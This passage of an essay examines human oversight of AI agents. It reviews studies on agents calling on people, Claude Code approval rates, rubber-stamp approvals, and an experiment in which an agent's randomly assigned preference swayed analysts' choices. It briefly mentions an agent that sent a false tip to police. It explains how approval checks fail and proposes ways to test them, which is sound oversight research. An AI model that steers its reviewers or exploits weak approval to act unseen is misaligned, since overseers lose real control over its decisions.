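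A fair test would give the same agent real answers to some questions and empty ones to others. If the real answers raised the score by more than 0.15, they would more than offset the loss from asking at every step. Asking less often could then keep most of the benefit with far fewer interruptions, but only if the agent could identify when to ask. This agent asked only one question voluntarily, which suggests that it couldn't.

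### Working as the agent's specialist

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent manage the whole job and call on a person as it would call on a piece of software. The agent works from a profile of the person's capabilities, information and decision-making authority. The person's capabilities and information can improve the result, but their authority applies even if the agent would have made a better choice itself.

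The experiment, published in February 2026, used GPT-4o. Sixteen people planned trips and another 16 outlined stories. Each person worked once with an agent that could call on them and once with an ordinary chatbot that otherwise had the same tools. Each session lasted 15 minutes.

| | Agent calls on the person | Person directs the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans, accuracy | 86.7% | 72.7% |
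| Stories, score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Stories, share of comparisons won with human raters | 61% | 37% |
| Stories, reported mental effort | 70.6 | 87.9 |

All four differences were statistically significant, but the drop in mental effort for travel planning was not. The agent asked mostly about preferences and choices between workable options, and one participant said it "did the dirty work".

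The main results don't include the agent working alone, so we can't tell whether calling on the person improved the plans or only did less harm than letting the person lead. The agent that called on people also had their profiles and guided them step by step, so an ordinary chatbot with a questionnaire and a good checklist might have achieved part of the gain. Tang and colleagues report only significant results, which makes the overall results look more favorable.

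Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent's guidance. This is a minor problem when planning a holiday, but a serious one when the person is there to exercise authority. An agent that decides when to ask, which options to show and how to describe them can leave a person with only nominal control over the decision.

### Setting goals and checking results

In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed, people mainly decided what to build and left the agent to decide how. People also seem to take large decisions more seriously than small ones. The same users who refuse 3% of individual commands reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. The 39% shows that people read the plans, but not that they are good at spotting dangerous ones, since a user may reject a plan only because they want a different feature.

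Experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Figures from the same Anthropic study on jc-aiwiki show that new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for the most experienced users. Interruptions rise from 5% to about 9%. People may be learning what to watch for. But users who give up on the product early never become experienced, so the two groups could have differed from the start.

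People can interrupt an agent only if someone is watching, and they can catch harm by checking the final result only if the harm is visible there. Neither condition held in Philadelphia, where a test report could have looked normal while the false tip sat in a police inbox. Besides setting goals, people therefore need to limit what the agent can reach or require approval for actions that affect outsiders.

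### When approval is real oversight

An approval protects anyone only if the reviewer could have refused for good reason. That takes time, information, competence and the power to refuse.

Time is the easiest part of human oversight to measure. Anthropic says permission prompts can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At 30 seconds each, 200 decisions take 100 minutes. If an employee made all 200 in ten minutes, according to the log, they spent an average of three seconds on each.

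Prompts also often leave out information. A prompt may show a command but not whether the files it sends will end up somewhere public. Anthropic improved its automated check mainly by giving it this kind of context, such as who can see a project and whether it contains unsaved changes. Nobody has tested how much better people would do with the same information, so part of the gap between 14% and 89% may come from differences in the information people and the automated check had.

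A reviewer is competent if they can recognize a bad result in the particular case. A senior manager may have the right job title but not know what a database command does. The reviewer also needs the power to refuse, which a button alone doesn't provide. If a refusal delays a release and the reviewer's boss always overrules it, the reviewer will stop refusing.

Rules that require human oversight often fail to secure these conditions. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) discusses Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 such policies. It concludes that low-level approval mainly creates compliance on paper and shifts the blame to whoever gave it. It also cites a 2026 study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points with longer use and comments fell by 22%. Better code could explain some of that change, but habitual approval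 would produce the same figures.

Even all four conditions may not be enough. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts evaluate a policy with Claude Code. The analysts were qualified, had the data and were free to choose. Four decisions about the analysis each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favor. The agent then argued honestly for that option, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. An option was therefore 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative.

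Both options were reasonable, so these choices were not mistakes, and an analyst with no strong opinion loses nothing by accepting a sensible suggestion. But a company may employ the analyst so that a person's judgment settles such questions, and here a coin flip settled most of them. The company would not have learned this from the analysts' own accounts. Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, but when they justified them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

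Accountability suffers in a similar way. A court or customer can still hold the analyst responsible, but the analyst may explain the decision by restating the agent's argument. Requiring a written justification for each approval won't show whether the person made the decision, because the agent can supply the justification too.

A company could use the coin flip to test its own approval process. It would have the agent favor a randomly chosen option when either is acceptable, then count how often reviewers choose that option. For decisions with a wrong answer, it could plant errors and count how often reviewers approve them. Both tests measure whether reviewers would ever reject the agent's choice, which can't be determined from a signature or a 97% approval rate.
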